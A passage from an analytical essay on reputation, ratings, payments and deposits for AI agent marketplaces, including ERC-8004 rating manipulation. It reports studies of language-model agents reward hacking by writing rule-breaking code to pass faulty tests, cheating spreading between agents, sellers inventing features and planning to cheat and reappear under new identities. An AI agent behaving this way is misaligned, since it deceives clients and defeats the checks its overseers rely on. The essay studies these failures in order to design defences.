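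A marketplace could get similar protection by treating the $5 as a budget shared by all the agents behind B's pipe. While one agent held a prepaid job, the others couldn't take one, and a theft would permanently use up the budget. The operator could then steal no more than the value of the real work it had done. But an honest group behind the same pipe would also have to take turns.

### Who wrote the ERC-8004 ratings

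The ERC-8004 registries have very little protection of this kind, because almost anyone can rate an agent. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by checking who had funded their accounts. A new blockchain account usually needs somebody to send it currency before it can pay the fee for posting a rating. They traced each reviewer to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder and so on, and flagged reviewers whose trails led back to the same account. They treated an account that had funded reviewers on two blockchains as a single source.

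| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Some of the groups are hard to explain as honest activity. One operator on Base funded 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one then became inactive. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and nearly three-quarters of those ratings were exactly 70.

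The last row of the table also gives the typical cost of manipulating an agent's score, because most agents have so few ratings that a single 100 raises the median agent's average to 90. Having more ratings gives little protection, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. A scoring service can block that attack by discarding values outside the scale, but it still has to deal with repeated 100s.

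The sums at stake were small too. Among agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments, the median had received $0.70 in total, still 259 times the cost of a fake rating. The study didn't measure whether any client had lost money by trusting a fake rating.

### How the funding test could be wrong

Two accounts with the same first funder don't necessarily have the same owner. An exchange that pays withdrawals from one ordinary account would be the first funder of thousands of strangers, and the test would flag them all unless somebody removed that account from the data. A company that sets up accounts for its customers would cause the same problem. Xiong and colleagues left out smart contracts as funders because many unrelated people use them, but the test then misses some fakes. The 80 accounts on Base, for example, got their money through a contract, and it took a separate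 trace to connect them. An operator can also evade the test by funding each account from a different source.

The flagged reviewers don't all appear to have been promoting their own agents. If they had been, removing their ratings should have lowered the scores of agents that still had other ratings. On Ethereum it did, by a median of 11 points. But on BNB Smart Chain scores rose by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base they hardly changed. Flagged reviewers on Base had rated 98.5% of the rated agents that had no registration file, and there is little to gain from praising an agent that can't be hired. That looks more like scripts rating agents indiscriminately than operators promoting particular ones.

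Few ratings came with evidence, but on Base 770 cited a payment, and the test flagged 713 of these. Of the 770, 669 contained a code that matched a real payment, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings cited real payments. Xiong and colleagues take the flags as a sign that such claims are worthless, since the registry doesn't check them. The reviewers may have paid themselves or copied the codes from other people's payments, but they may also have been genuine customers whose accounts came from one company.

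The flagged percentages are therefore better read as estimates of coordination than of fraud. Even without them, there is a case against relying on the ratings, because only 5.1% of ratings on Base came from accounts that had ever sent anyone the kind of payment x402 uses.

### Repairing the registry

Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard scale for overall ratings, a limit on how much each reviewer can count, and a median or trimmed average instead of a plain average. A limit per reviewer would help, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

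Using the median instead of the average protects good agents from fake low ratings, but it also lets bad agents repair their scores with fewer fake high ones. It would take about 20 fake zeros, not three, to ruin the score of the agent rated 97. But the operator of the agent rated 41 would need only 21 fake 100s to outnumber its 20 real ratings and get a median of 100, compared with 98 to get an average of 90.

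They also want each rating to refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. This would stop people from rating agents they had never dealt with, but an operator can still pay its own agent. They also suggest giving more weight to larger payments, which has the same weakness. An operator could send $1,000 from one of its accounts to another, get a heavily weighted rating for only the transaction fee, and use the same $1,000 again a minute later.

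Proof of payment works much better against slander than against fake praise. To post a bad rating, an attacker would have to pay its rival $10 for a job, and it would lose that money unless the rival refunded it.

Their remaining proposals are to group reviewers by funder and cap each group's influence, to require deposits that dishonest reviewers can lose, and to hide agents that aren't working. The cap would make fakes harder to organise, but if a company funds its customers' accounts, it would also silence most of its genuine customers.

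### Ratings from payments alone

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a score around the difference between paying yourself and paying someone else. Working at Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USDC, they used 66.1 million x402 payments from 23 March to 26 August 2026 rather than asking for ratings. The payments totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Suppose the research agent has paid a translation service, and another buyer has paid both that service and a labeller. This gives the labeller some standing with the research agent, limited by the smallest of the three payments. An attacker can fake the other buyer and its payment to the labeller for the price of the fees. But the fake buyer must also pay the translation service, and the attacker doesn't get that money back.

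Ramji and colleagues compared three ways of adding up such routes. Suppose the research agent has paid the translation service $4. One other buyer has paid the service and the labeller $8 each, and another has paid them $1 each. Plain maximum flow gives the labeller a score of 4, because the research agent's own $4 limits the total. Their "sum" score applies the $4 limit to each of the other buyers separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The "amplified" score multiplies the $4 by the number of other buyers and lets them share the resulting $8 limit, so the larger buyer can use more of it and the labeller gets 8.

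For all three, Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker's score can't exceed what it spends at outside services, however many buyers it invents. This is because each dollar of score requires a fake buyer to have actually spent a dollar at a service the research agent already uses.

They tested the scores on 813 buyers who, in the month after 21 June, paid an established provider they hadn't used before. A typical buyer had 370 candidates. For each score, they checked how often it ranked the buyer's actual choice first, then added a fake provider and calculated the cheapest way to push it up every buyer's list:

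| Score | Ranked actual choice first | Cost of first place on all 813 lists | Cost of a top-25 place on all lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers with a provider in common | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Maximum flow is hard to manipulate but a poor guide, because it often gives several candidates the same score. The amplified score is about as accurate as counting buyers with a provider in common, and faking first place costs 23 times as much. Counting the different days on which a buyer had paid a provider did slightly better, at 25.5%. It also forces an attacker to wait, though Ramji and colleagues could not put a price on the delay.

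The $8,259 is a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days, or about $10 per buyer. That is a strong deterrent when most payments are a cent, but a weaker one for large jobs, because the cost of the attack depends on what a buyer has already spent, not on what it is about to spend. An attacker could have paid $291 to take first place with the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612. If that buyer then paid $1,000 in advance for one job, the attack would have been well worth the cost. A limit on job size like the one in *Bazaar* would help.

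The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of the services the buyer already uses, which may be hard to guarantee. An attacker could sell a cheap, honest translation service to thousands of clients, then have fake buyers pay that service at no cost beyond the fees.

### What payments don't record

In the payment record, a client that paid $10 and got random labels looks exactly like one that paid $10 and got good work. Repeat payments give some information about quality, since satisfied clients are more likely to come back, but 51% of the buyer-provider pairs in the test data had only one payment.

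Hoffman and colleagues describe a general trade-off: a system that counts only positive information is immune to slander, but honest participants can't use it to warn one another. In Anduin's case, the agent rated 41 would not have that rating. Its standing would come from its past payments, and another theft would raise it. The score can show what similar buyers use, but it does little to punish misconduct.

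A client could combine ratings with payment records by counting only ratings from reviewers it is linked to through payments. The ERC-8004 registry already allows this, because its summary function requires the caller to list the reviewers whose ratings should be included. Nobody has tested the combination at scale, and the registries hold so few ratings that many clients would get an empty summary.

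### Buying a way back

Write F for the cost of faking enough good conduct to return to good standing. An operator whose agent has just cheated can pay F and have an agent worth V_G again, so the offence costs it no more than F in the next period. The condition for honesty becomes

g ≤ δF

This follows from the earlier conditions if the price of a fake recovery, F, replaces the price of a new identity. For the $6 offence, F has to be at least $6.67. At the median prices in the ERC-8004 registries, the 98 ratings that raise the agent's score from 41 to 90 cost $0.26 on Base and $5.39 on Ethereum, both below that minimum.

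When F is this low, an agent with a score of 97 has hardly more reason to behave than one with a score of 41. The high score is valuable, but it is so cheap to repair that the threat of losing it does little to deter misbehavior.

Making recovery harder doesn't fix this. The table compares an honest agent that serves its probation after a false black mark with a cheat that hires itself, at about two cents per job in payment and rating fees:

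| Probationary jobs | Honest agent loses | Cheat pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6.84 | 4 cents |
| 10 | $23.45 | 20 cents |

Eight more jobs cost the honest agent another $16.61 and the cheat another 16 cents. The cheat can also finish in minutes and take the clients that the honest agent is still waiting for. These rules put operators who object to fake ratings at a disadvantage, and some operators with honest agents will start buying them too.

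Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, points out that rules that make trust rise slowly and fall fast, or that limit how quickly anyone can gain reputation, work only if identities aren't free. During a minimum waiting period, a cheat loses as much business as an honest agent does, unless the cheat has a spare identity to work under.

Strike limits ignore praise, so an agent can't buy its way back, but a rival can pay to have it excluded. If unverified bad ratings count as strikes and the limit is three, a rival on Base can get an honest agent permanently excluded for less than a cent. Requiring proof of payment would raise the cost to $30 in prepaid jobs.

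A recovery rule therefore needs to count only work done for clients whose independence is expensive to fake. For instance, a client could ignore probationary jobs until the reviewers behind them had spent at least $7 at services the client already used. Faking a recovery would then cost more than the $6 gained from the offence. But the $7 must count only once, or the operator could use the same fake reviewers to restore its reputation after every theft.

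### The price for newcomers

Scores like these can't rate an agent that nobody in the asker's circle has hired. Anduin leaves a new provider unrated until it receives a payment from a buyer who shares a provider with the asker. The test on 813 buyers covered only providers that at least two buyers had already paid, which left out the hardest cases. Even so, the list of candidates omitted the provider the buyer actually chose in 9% of cases when it was based on 90 days of payments, and in nearly 30% when it was based on only 15 days.

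New buyers have the same difficulty, since a buyer that has never paid anyone has no starting point. Ramji and colleagues suggest that it begin with a curated list, and a single payment is then enough to produce some ratings. But of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day record, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following month.

An honest newcomer can get onto a buyer's list the same way an attacker can, by spending money at the services that buyer uses. The $10 per buyer is therefore an entry fee as well as a defence. It costs nothing extra if the newcomer needed those services anyway, as a labelling agent might need computing power. Otherwise it resembles the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, and established providers again collect the money. The newcomer must pay separately in each part of the market, and again once the payments are more than 90 days old, so the arrangement favours operators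 with cash.

Ranking methods that resist fake identities can also rank established agents less accurately. In Prost's simulations, each account's rank depended on its weakest signal of quality. Networks of fake identities lost rank once their activity passed a fairly low level, but the ranks of honest accounts matched their quality less closely.

An agent trying to recover its reputation faces much the same obstacle as a newcomer. One good job improves a public average that every client sees, but when each client's score for the agent is based on that client's own contacts, the job helps only with clients connected to the one who hired it. An agent that has lost its standing across the market therefore has to win it back one group of connected clients at a time.

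## Whether language-model agents respond to a reputation

Even a score that nobody can fake deters cheating only if it influences whoever or whatever decides how the work gets done. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the decision-maker is an operator who wants to make money. But the operator of the labelling agent may be asleep when a client's $10 arrives, leaving a language model to choose between labelling the photographs and inventing the labels. The model doesn't keep the $10 or lose money if cheating drives clients away.

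### Three reasons to protect a score

If a lower score means less income, the operator has a reason to buy a better model, test it and forbid invented labels, even if the model is given no information about the score. That reason disappears when trust is exhausted, and the operator may then stop testing or switch to a cheaper model.

The model may also take the score into account because its instructions tell it to or because other software keeps the score in its memory. Whether a score of 41 removes this reason depends on the wording of its instructions. An instruction never to invent labels applies at any score, but an agent told to maximise its long-run profit could conclude that its rating is no longer worth protecting.

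Training may also have left the model with a habit of honest work that doesn't depend on having a good score. A low score might still undermine that habit, because models often play the part their instructions describe. A model that reads that it is a notorious cheat might start to cheat.

### The argument against rating agents

In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that reputation mechanisms don't fit language-model agents at all. They list eight conditions for a reputation to work. The rated party must keep one identity, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly and remember what happened. Others must be able to observe its conduct and learn from its punishment. Losing standing must hurt the rated party, and a new identity must be hard to get. People roughly meet these conditions because each has a single lasting body that feels pain and can't be copied.

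An agent has no such body. Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose distinct personality states share a name but not always their memories. They argue that agents are easy to copy and replace, which again raises the problem of whitewashing. They also argue that an agent's parts are replaceable, its behaviour doesn't last, it feels no sanction, and punishment can't reform it.

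### Replaceable parts

An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools, stored memories and the code that connects them. The operator can change any of these overnight and keep the agent's name. An ERC-8004 record stays with an identity even if the program behind it changes, so an operator could earn a score of 97 with an expensive model and then use it to sell the work of a cheap one.

Language-model agents do respond to what they are told about how their work will be judged, and even a small change can matter. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by writing code that broke the rules. Among agents with no colleagues' work to look at, 4 of 68 cheated. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of another 68 such agents cheated.

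Replacing an agent's parts weakens its reputation score more as a guide to future behavior than as a penalty for bad behavior. After a change of model, the old ratings no longer describe the agent well, but its operator still loses income if the new ratings are bad.

### Behaviour that doesn't last

A model's behaviour can change even if its operator changes nothing. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, attribute this to language models themselves, which keep no state between calls, respond partly at random and are sensitive to wording. Asking the agent whether it has changed may not help, because it can keep describing itself the same way while the state that governs its behaviour drifts (*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, 2026).

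Other agents can cause the change too. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues studied more than 2,500 conversations between agents and found that some agents abandoned their assigned roles and began to mirror their partners. In a negotiation, a buyer's agent might end up arguing the seller's case.

However, behaviour that changes with the situation can still be predictable. One model in Vaid's study cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone and 94% of the time after seeing a colleague's cheat accepted. Another, Claude Opus 5.5, saw accepted cheats in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. A client who knew the model and the setting could have made a good guess about how either model would behave. A single score averaged over both settings would have misrepresented the first model.

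Separate records for different kinds of work would help. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes such a system, in which results checked by experts count for more than results checked by a simple automatic test. In its example, a security audit of a contract handling $10 million, an agent with 500 debugging jobs gets no credit for them and loses out to a newer agent that has done 30 expert-checked audits. The paper includes no experiment, and the system wouldn't catch an agent that audits honestly until it finds something worth stealing.

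### Sanctions that nobody feels

Losing a client doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and as far as anyone knows it doesn't cause the model pain. Hu and colleagues contrast this with people, in whom social exclusion activates a brain region that also responds to physical pain.

Deterrence can work on an agent that feels no pain, just as a chess program protects its queen without dreading the loss. The condition for honesty requires only that the agent's choice depend on future income. The practical difficulty is getting a language model to take that income into account when it chooses.

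In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents respond to a reputation by having them write competing product listings. Inventing features attracted buyers but also led to complaints, which lowered the merchant's star rating and later sales. The researchers ran 30 simulated markets, each with 30 merchants and six rounds, using four models.

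A falling rating alone barely changed how much the merchants invented. They invented less when the software added a short note after each fall, reminding them to watch their rating and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. When the merchants kept this note in memory, the share of added features that were invented fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two worst models, and by 17 and 34 points in the others. A general note of the same length that didn't mention ratings had no effect.

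Explaining the rule didn't work nearly as well. When the prompt explained in every round how invented features lowered ratings and sales, merchants often wrote about correcting themselves, but about half the features they added were still invented.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants were acting out of self-interest, but one of their own results makes this doubtful. When the reminder appeared in every round, merchants also became honest in markets where they lost nothing by lying. Many of them may have taken the reminder as a hint to be honest. The difference matters for agents with the lowest reputation scores, because once an agent has nothing left to lose, self-interest no longer keeps it honest, but software can still repeat the hint.

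The design reminds merchants only after their ratings fall, and a rating of zero can't fall. A merchant that drew enough complaints to stay at zero would get no more reminders and would have to rely on whatever it had kept in memory. Merchants without memory went back to inventing features whenever their ratings recovered.

Agents that do think about profit may also notice when they can gain by cheating. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a market in which GPT-4o agents sold goods to buyers. A seller earned $4 from an honest sale of a high-quality product and $6 from passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. When ratings were the only safeguard, all the sellers showed an intention to cheat before the market closed, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. The researchers measured these intentions by questioning sellers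 before they acted, and the questions may have prompted some of the intentions. Even so, the models could recognise when a reputation was about to become worthless.

### Rehabilitation without remorse

Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail" to argue that punishment can't reform an agent. If an operator writes into an agent's context that it has been punished, the agent may apologize and state good intentions, but when the operator clears the context, the agent loses anything it learned. A better model could replace the agent, but that would be a repair rather than moral growth.

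In the merchant experiment, memory kept the invented share at about 20% and 16% in the two worst models. Forgetting can also be useful. Among Vaid's agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had come with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes. An operator may therefore be able to remove a bad habit by starting a new conversation, though this could also remove a good one.

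The operator can't be relied on to carry out the repair, because a better model brings in no extra income if the old record is so bad that no client will return.

### Apologies and later conduct

Some forgiveness mechanisms, such as Binmad and Li's, give credit for an apology. This makes sense only if agents that apologise go on to behave better. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in 8,640 short games. Two copies of the same model were told how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, each decided whether to apologise, and then both chose their next move.

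The table covers games without compensation in which one copy had betrayed a cooperative partner and then apologised:

| Model | Apologiser cooperated next | Partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Claude's apologies were informative, because it cooperated only 41% of the time when it hadn't apologised. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after nearly every betrayal, so their apologies were no help in telling one case from another. Mistral apologised even after its partner had betrayed it. In all 30 such games without any earlier history, both copies apologised and then defected.

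Ufeoshi and colleagues also let agents offer compensation by taking on some of the partner's penalty. When an agent had just betrayed its partner, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation if they came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but not if they came from Claude or Mistral. Compensation was an imperfect test of sincerity because each game ended after the next move and the penalties had no further consequences.

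*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tests an apology made through actions alone. Two Gemini agents repeatedly chose how much to produce, and both earned more if both limited production. They had settled on 3.75 units each when the researchers forced one to produce 5.625. Its partner retaliated by producing 5. The researchers then cut the offender's output to 2.5, and the partner returned to 3.75. By the game's formula, the offender earned 21.9 in the round with the cut, compared with 28.1 under mutual cooperation.

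That is closer to repayment than to an apology, and it worked immediately. But this was a single test, and the study's sample instructions for a related game were to match cooperative partners and punish exploitative ones. If these agents had similar instructions, the prompt may partly explain the quick forgiveness. The agents also stopped cooperating as the final round approached, when little future cooperation was left to protect.

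### Owners who bear the loss

The most obvious reply to Hu and colleagues is that firms change their parts too. A restaurant can replace its chef, menu and furniture and still have a reputation, because the owner loses money when customers stay away. Likewise, the labelling agent's operator loses the same future income whichever model invented the labels.

Hu and colleagues answer that a firm's reputation ultimately rests on people: shareholders lose wealth, employees lose jobs and executives may face prosecution. Many agents also have a person behind them who can lose money. By the same reasoning, reputation can discipline such an agent through its operator, even if every premise about the model is true.

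The reply fails when the operator who loses money doesn't control the work. Suppose the labelling agent passes half the photographs to another agent, which relies on a model that its supplier changed last night. The labelling agent's operator takes the blame for errors it didn't choose and may not understand. Longer chains of delegation make this more common.

It also fails when nobody is in charge of the agent. Hu and colleagues cite agents created by other agents and abandoned agents that are still running. If such an agent has to pay for its own computing, losing its clients may eventually shut it down. That would remove a bad agent from the market, but it wouldn't deter one unless the risk of shutdown changed the model's behavior.

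Gatta and colleagues note that even an operator in full control may be able to avoid the loss by running several agents under different names. An agent can also cheat many clients before its operator can react. At 100 jobs an hour, an agent that starts inventing labels at midnight will have cheated 800 clients by eight in the morning. Fear of a bad score can lead the operator to test the agent beforehand or repair it afterwards, but it can't stop the cheating while the operator is asleep.

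So the reply applies to agents with an identifiable operator who controls them and expects to stay in business. Hu and colleagues go too far in concluding that reputation is structurally inapplicable to those agents. Their preferred alternative, monitoring agents continuously and restricting them when they misbehave, would be valuable for other agents.

### Cooperation with and without reputations

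Before language models, researchers studied reputation with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Anastassacos and colleagues found that agents given a reputation mechanism had to learn both what a good reputation meant and which conduct deserved one, and that they often settled into patterns with little cooperation. Cooperation became stable when the researchers added some agents with fixed, helpful strategies and rewarded agents for strategies that would do well against copies of themselves.

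Later work in this tradition has changed how scores are updated. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) uses a rule that can give low-scoring agents a larger reward for cooperating and high-scoring agents a larger penalty for defecting. Agents with the lowest scores can therefore recover fastest by cooperating.

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about reputation, so they may not need to learn from scratch what a good or bad one means. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system in which agents write short assessments of themselves and one another, each with a score from −1 to 1. The agents can also gossip and choose whom to deal with again.

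Twenty agents, some public-spirited and some selfish, played three games. One was the prisoner's dilemma. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, one agent invested money with another that could break its promise about sharing the returns. The table gives the average rate of cooperation at the end of five runs:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
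|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little, perhaps because about 90% of it was positive in the game where Ren and colleagues analysed it. Reputations had a very large effect, but it's unclear how much of it came from agents protecting their scores. Writing about how others saw them may have reminded agents to behave well, like the note to the merchants. Cooperative agents could also have done better simply by avoiding selfish ones.

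Conditions were also favourable. Hu and colleagues point out that the agents had lasting identities and stable configurations, and that nobody was trying to manipulate the ratings. The main experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, though Ren and colleagues also checked their results with three other models.

Agents with good reputations formed tight clusters and cut their links to those with bad ones. Agents with low scores also cooperated less, but this doesn't show that isolation made them cooperate less, because defecting would have earned them low scores even if the scores had no effect on them. The main results don't show what the isolated agents did next, whether they improved, gave up or defected more.

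*CoopEval* (2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation among language models and found reputation significantly less effective than having the same agents meet repeatedly. Agents given additional information about a partner's past cooperated slightly less. Models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. If agents in a marketplace behaved this way, even an honest agent might do better under a new name.

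### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment on how a language-model agent behaves when it can never repair its score. In Yang and colleagues' markets, ratings recovered a little in every round unless complaints outweighed the recovery. *SODE* (2026) includes a test with public scores from −5 to +5 and varies whether the agent's own choice will go on its record, but the low scores belong to the agent's partner. Exhausted trust is therefore a well-founded prediction about operators that has not been tested on models.

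An inexpensive experiment could extend the earlier idea of giving copies of an agent the same job but different scores. One copy would have a 97, another a 41 that good work could raise, and the third a 41 that could never change. If only the copy with the fixed score cheated, the model would probably be reasoning about what it had left to lose. If both copies at 41 cheated, they might be behaving as a low score suggests they would, or the chance to recover might be too weak an incentive. If all three worked honestly, the researchers would have found a habit of honest work that persists at a low score, at least for that model and that temptation.

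### Keeping distrusted agents together

Permanent exclusion and partner choice can both leave distrusted agents dealing mainly with one another. Vaid's experiments suggest that this could make them cheat more, because agents copied the cheating they saw.

In the largest experiments, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents said nothing, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

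One example did most of the damage. In a separate test, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats that an agent could see:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Vaid didn't sort agents by reputation, and every task was a programming problem, so applying these results to a group of low-rated traders is an inference. If they do apply, one agent whose successful cheating is visible to everyone might be enough to make a probation group harmful.

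Separating distrusted agents could still protect the others. Cheating spread to 26% of agents in networks where linked agents had neighbours in common, and to 34% in networks where Vaid had shuffled the links. This difference is consistent with tightly connected groups limiting the spread of cheating, but the experiment was too small to settle whether they do.

Honest colleagues reduced cheating when they spoke up. With one cheater present and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one message naming the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two messages, 2 did. When agents saw honest colleagues fail the faulty test without warning anyone, they became somewhat more likely to cheat. A marketplace could therefore give each agent on probation its own small jobs for ordinary clients, without showing it how other distrusted agents work.

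Public records of cheating may also need some care, because a registry that published exactly how an agent had cheated could teach others to do the same. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed on the shared record, and 59 of 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. A registry could instead publish the finding and share the method only with investigators, but clients would then find it harder to spot false accusations.

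### When the model, prompt or tools change

Hu and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. Taken literally, this would erase an agent's record after every job that adds to its memory. They acknowledge that how finely to distinguish between configurations is an unsolved problem.

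If every change to an agent fully resets its reputation, an operator can erase a bad record by changing one word of the prompt, which is whitewashing without even a new name. Operators of agents with good reputations might also delay security fixes, because installing one would erase the reputation. But if changes never affect the record, an operator can build a reputation with a good model and then use that reputation to sell a bad model's work.

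Keeping part of an agent's record when it changes avoids the extremes of keeping all of it or none. Suppose a marketplace uses a Beta score and multiplies an agent's totals of positive and negative ratings by some fraction whenever the agent changes. The table shows two agents with 100 ratings each. The good agent has 97 positive ratings and switches to a model that gets 12 of its next 20 jobs right. The bad agent has 41 positive ratings and switches to a model that gets all of its next ten jobs right.

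| Weight kept | Good agent after the switch | After 20 more jobs | Bad agent after the switch | After 10 more jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96 | 90 | 41 | 46 |
| A tenth | 89 | 71 | 43 | 69 |
| None | 50 | 59 | 50 | 92 |

If the marketplace keeps a tenth of the weight, the switch itself hardly improves the bad agent's score, so a cosmetic change gains its operator almost nothing. Real improvements and declines both show up quickly. The marketplace needs to limit how often the rule applies, because repeated changes would move any score towards 50. The rule also makes fake ratings more powerful just after a change, when there is less genuine evidence to outweigh them.

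The right fraction depends on how much the change affects the agent's work, which is hard to judge from the size of the edit. Adding one sentence made many of Vaid's programmers cheat. A marketplace could instead run the old and new versions on the same sample of past jobs and keep more of the record when their results agree. This tests ability much better than honesty, because the operator can submit a well-behaved version for the test and then run a different one.

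If the marketplace records thefts separately from errors, marks for theft should remain after a change of model. The operator who profited is still there, and cancelling the mark would remove the operator's reason to avoid another theft.

All this assumes that somebody reports the change. Operators have a reason to hide a switch to a cheaper model, and they may not know about some changes themselves, because Hu and colleagues note that companies supplying models update them without notice. If nobody reports the change, the reputation system has to rely on ordinary decay.

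## Deposits, escrow and accountable operators

The agent rated 41 has almost no future income to lose, but its operator could put up money that it forfeits as soon as the agent cheats. With a deposit of D, and if every theft leads to forfeiture, the condition for honesty becomes

g ≤ D + δ(V(s) − V(s⁻))

For an agent with exhausted trust, the last term is close to zero, so the deposit has to cover the whole $6 that the agent gains by inventing labels. If only half the thefts led to forfeiture, the deposit would have to be $12. Deposits also work on agents with no future to protect, such as one that will run for only an afternoon. Unlike an entry fee, a deposit is returned to an agent that behaves well.

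There is some evidence that sellers respond to having money at risk. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, ran an experiment with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of product sales. Staked claims, in which sellers risk money on what their advertisements promise, limited deceptive selling. However, the participants were people. In the merchant experiments, language models barely reacted to a falling rating alone, so a deposit may influence agents mainly through their operators.

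### What a deposit costs an honest agent

Gatta and colleagues added deposits to their model, in which an agent either earns a fee, f, on each unit of business clients entrust to it or takes a share, θ, of that business and starts again. The deposit is a fixed fraction, k, of the agent's volume. With the deposit, a cheat keeps θ − k of each unit instead of θ. An honest agent earns f − ak instead of f, where a is the cost per period of locking up one unit of money, such as lost interest.

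An agent that cheats loses the deposit k once, while an honest agent bears a cost of ak in every period to keep it locked up. The present value of that recurring cost is ak ÷ (1 − δ), so for an agent with plenty of business, the deposit favours honesty if a is less than 1 − δ.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, so 1 − δ is 5%, and the deposit is $10. If locked capital costs 3% per period, an honest agent pays 30 cents each period, or $6 in total, and the deposit tips the balance towards honesty by $4. If capital costs 5.5%, the total is $11, and the deposit tips the balance towards cheating by $1. (This leaves out the deposits that a cheat must post after it restarts, which matter more to agents with little business.)

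Even so, Gatta and colleagues proved that a larger deposit never enlarges the set of agents that cheat. They assume that capital costs less than the fee, so whenever capital costs more than 1 − δ, the fee does too. The future fees on a unit of business are then worth more than the unit itself, so an agent with a lot of business would not be close to cheating even without a deposit. With a fee of 0.06, a re-entry cost of 0.05 and capital at 5.5%, a deposit of 0.2 cuts the advantage of honesty from 0.54 to 0.52 for an agent with a volume of 1, so the agent still does better by being honest.

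The proof also requires that scores hardly move, that every cheat restarts from the same low position, and that the deposit is smaller than what a cheat can take. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer, larger deposits still generally reduced cheating. But if the cost of capital used up the whole fee, honest work would lose money, and a larger deposit might create more cheats. They leave this "over-staking" case to future work.

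The model also assumes that forfeiture is perfectly accurate. If evaluators caught only half of all thefts, the deposit would help only if the cost of capital were less than half of 1 − δ. Mistakenly taking honest agents' deposits in 1% of periods would hurt them about as much as raising the cost of capital from 3% to 4%.

Their formulas can show how large a deposit has to be. The table extends two of the earlier examples, with capital at 3% per period:

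| Deposit as a share of volume | δ = 0.9, re-entry costs 0.05 | δ = 0.95, re-entry is free |
|---|---|---|
| None | Volume above 0.45 cheats | Volume below 0.27 cheats |
| 5% | Above 0.69 | Below 0.24 |
| 10% | Nobody | Below 0.21 |
| 40% | Nobody | Below 0.09 |
| 66% | Nobody | Below 0.01 |

In the middle column, the danger is that well-regarded agents will exploit their reputations by cheating. A deposit of about 8% prevents this, even though a cheat could take 70%, because the prospect of losing future fees already offsets most of the gain. In the last column, the cheats are agents with little standing, and the deposit has to be nearly as large as what they can steal. A marketplace that sets the same percentage for everyone will therefore require too large a deposit from well-regarded agents or too small a deposit from those with little standing.

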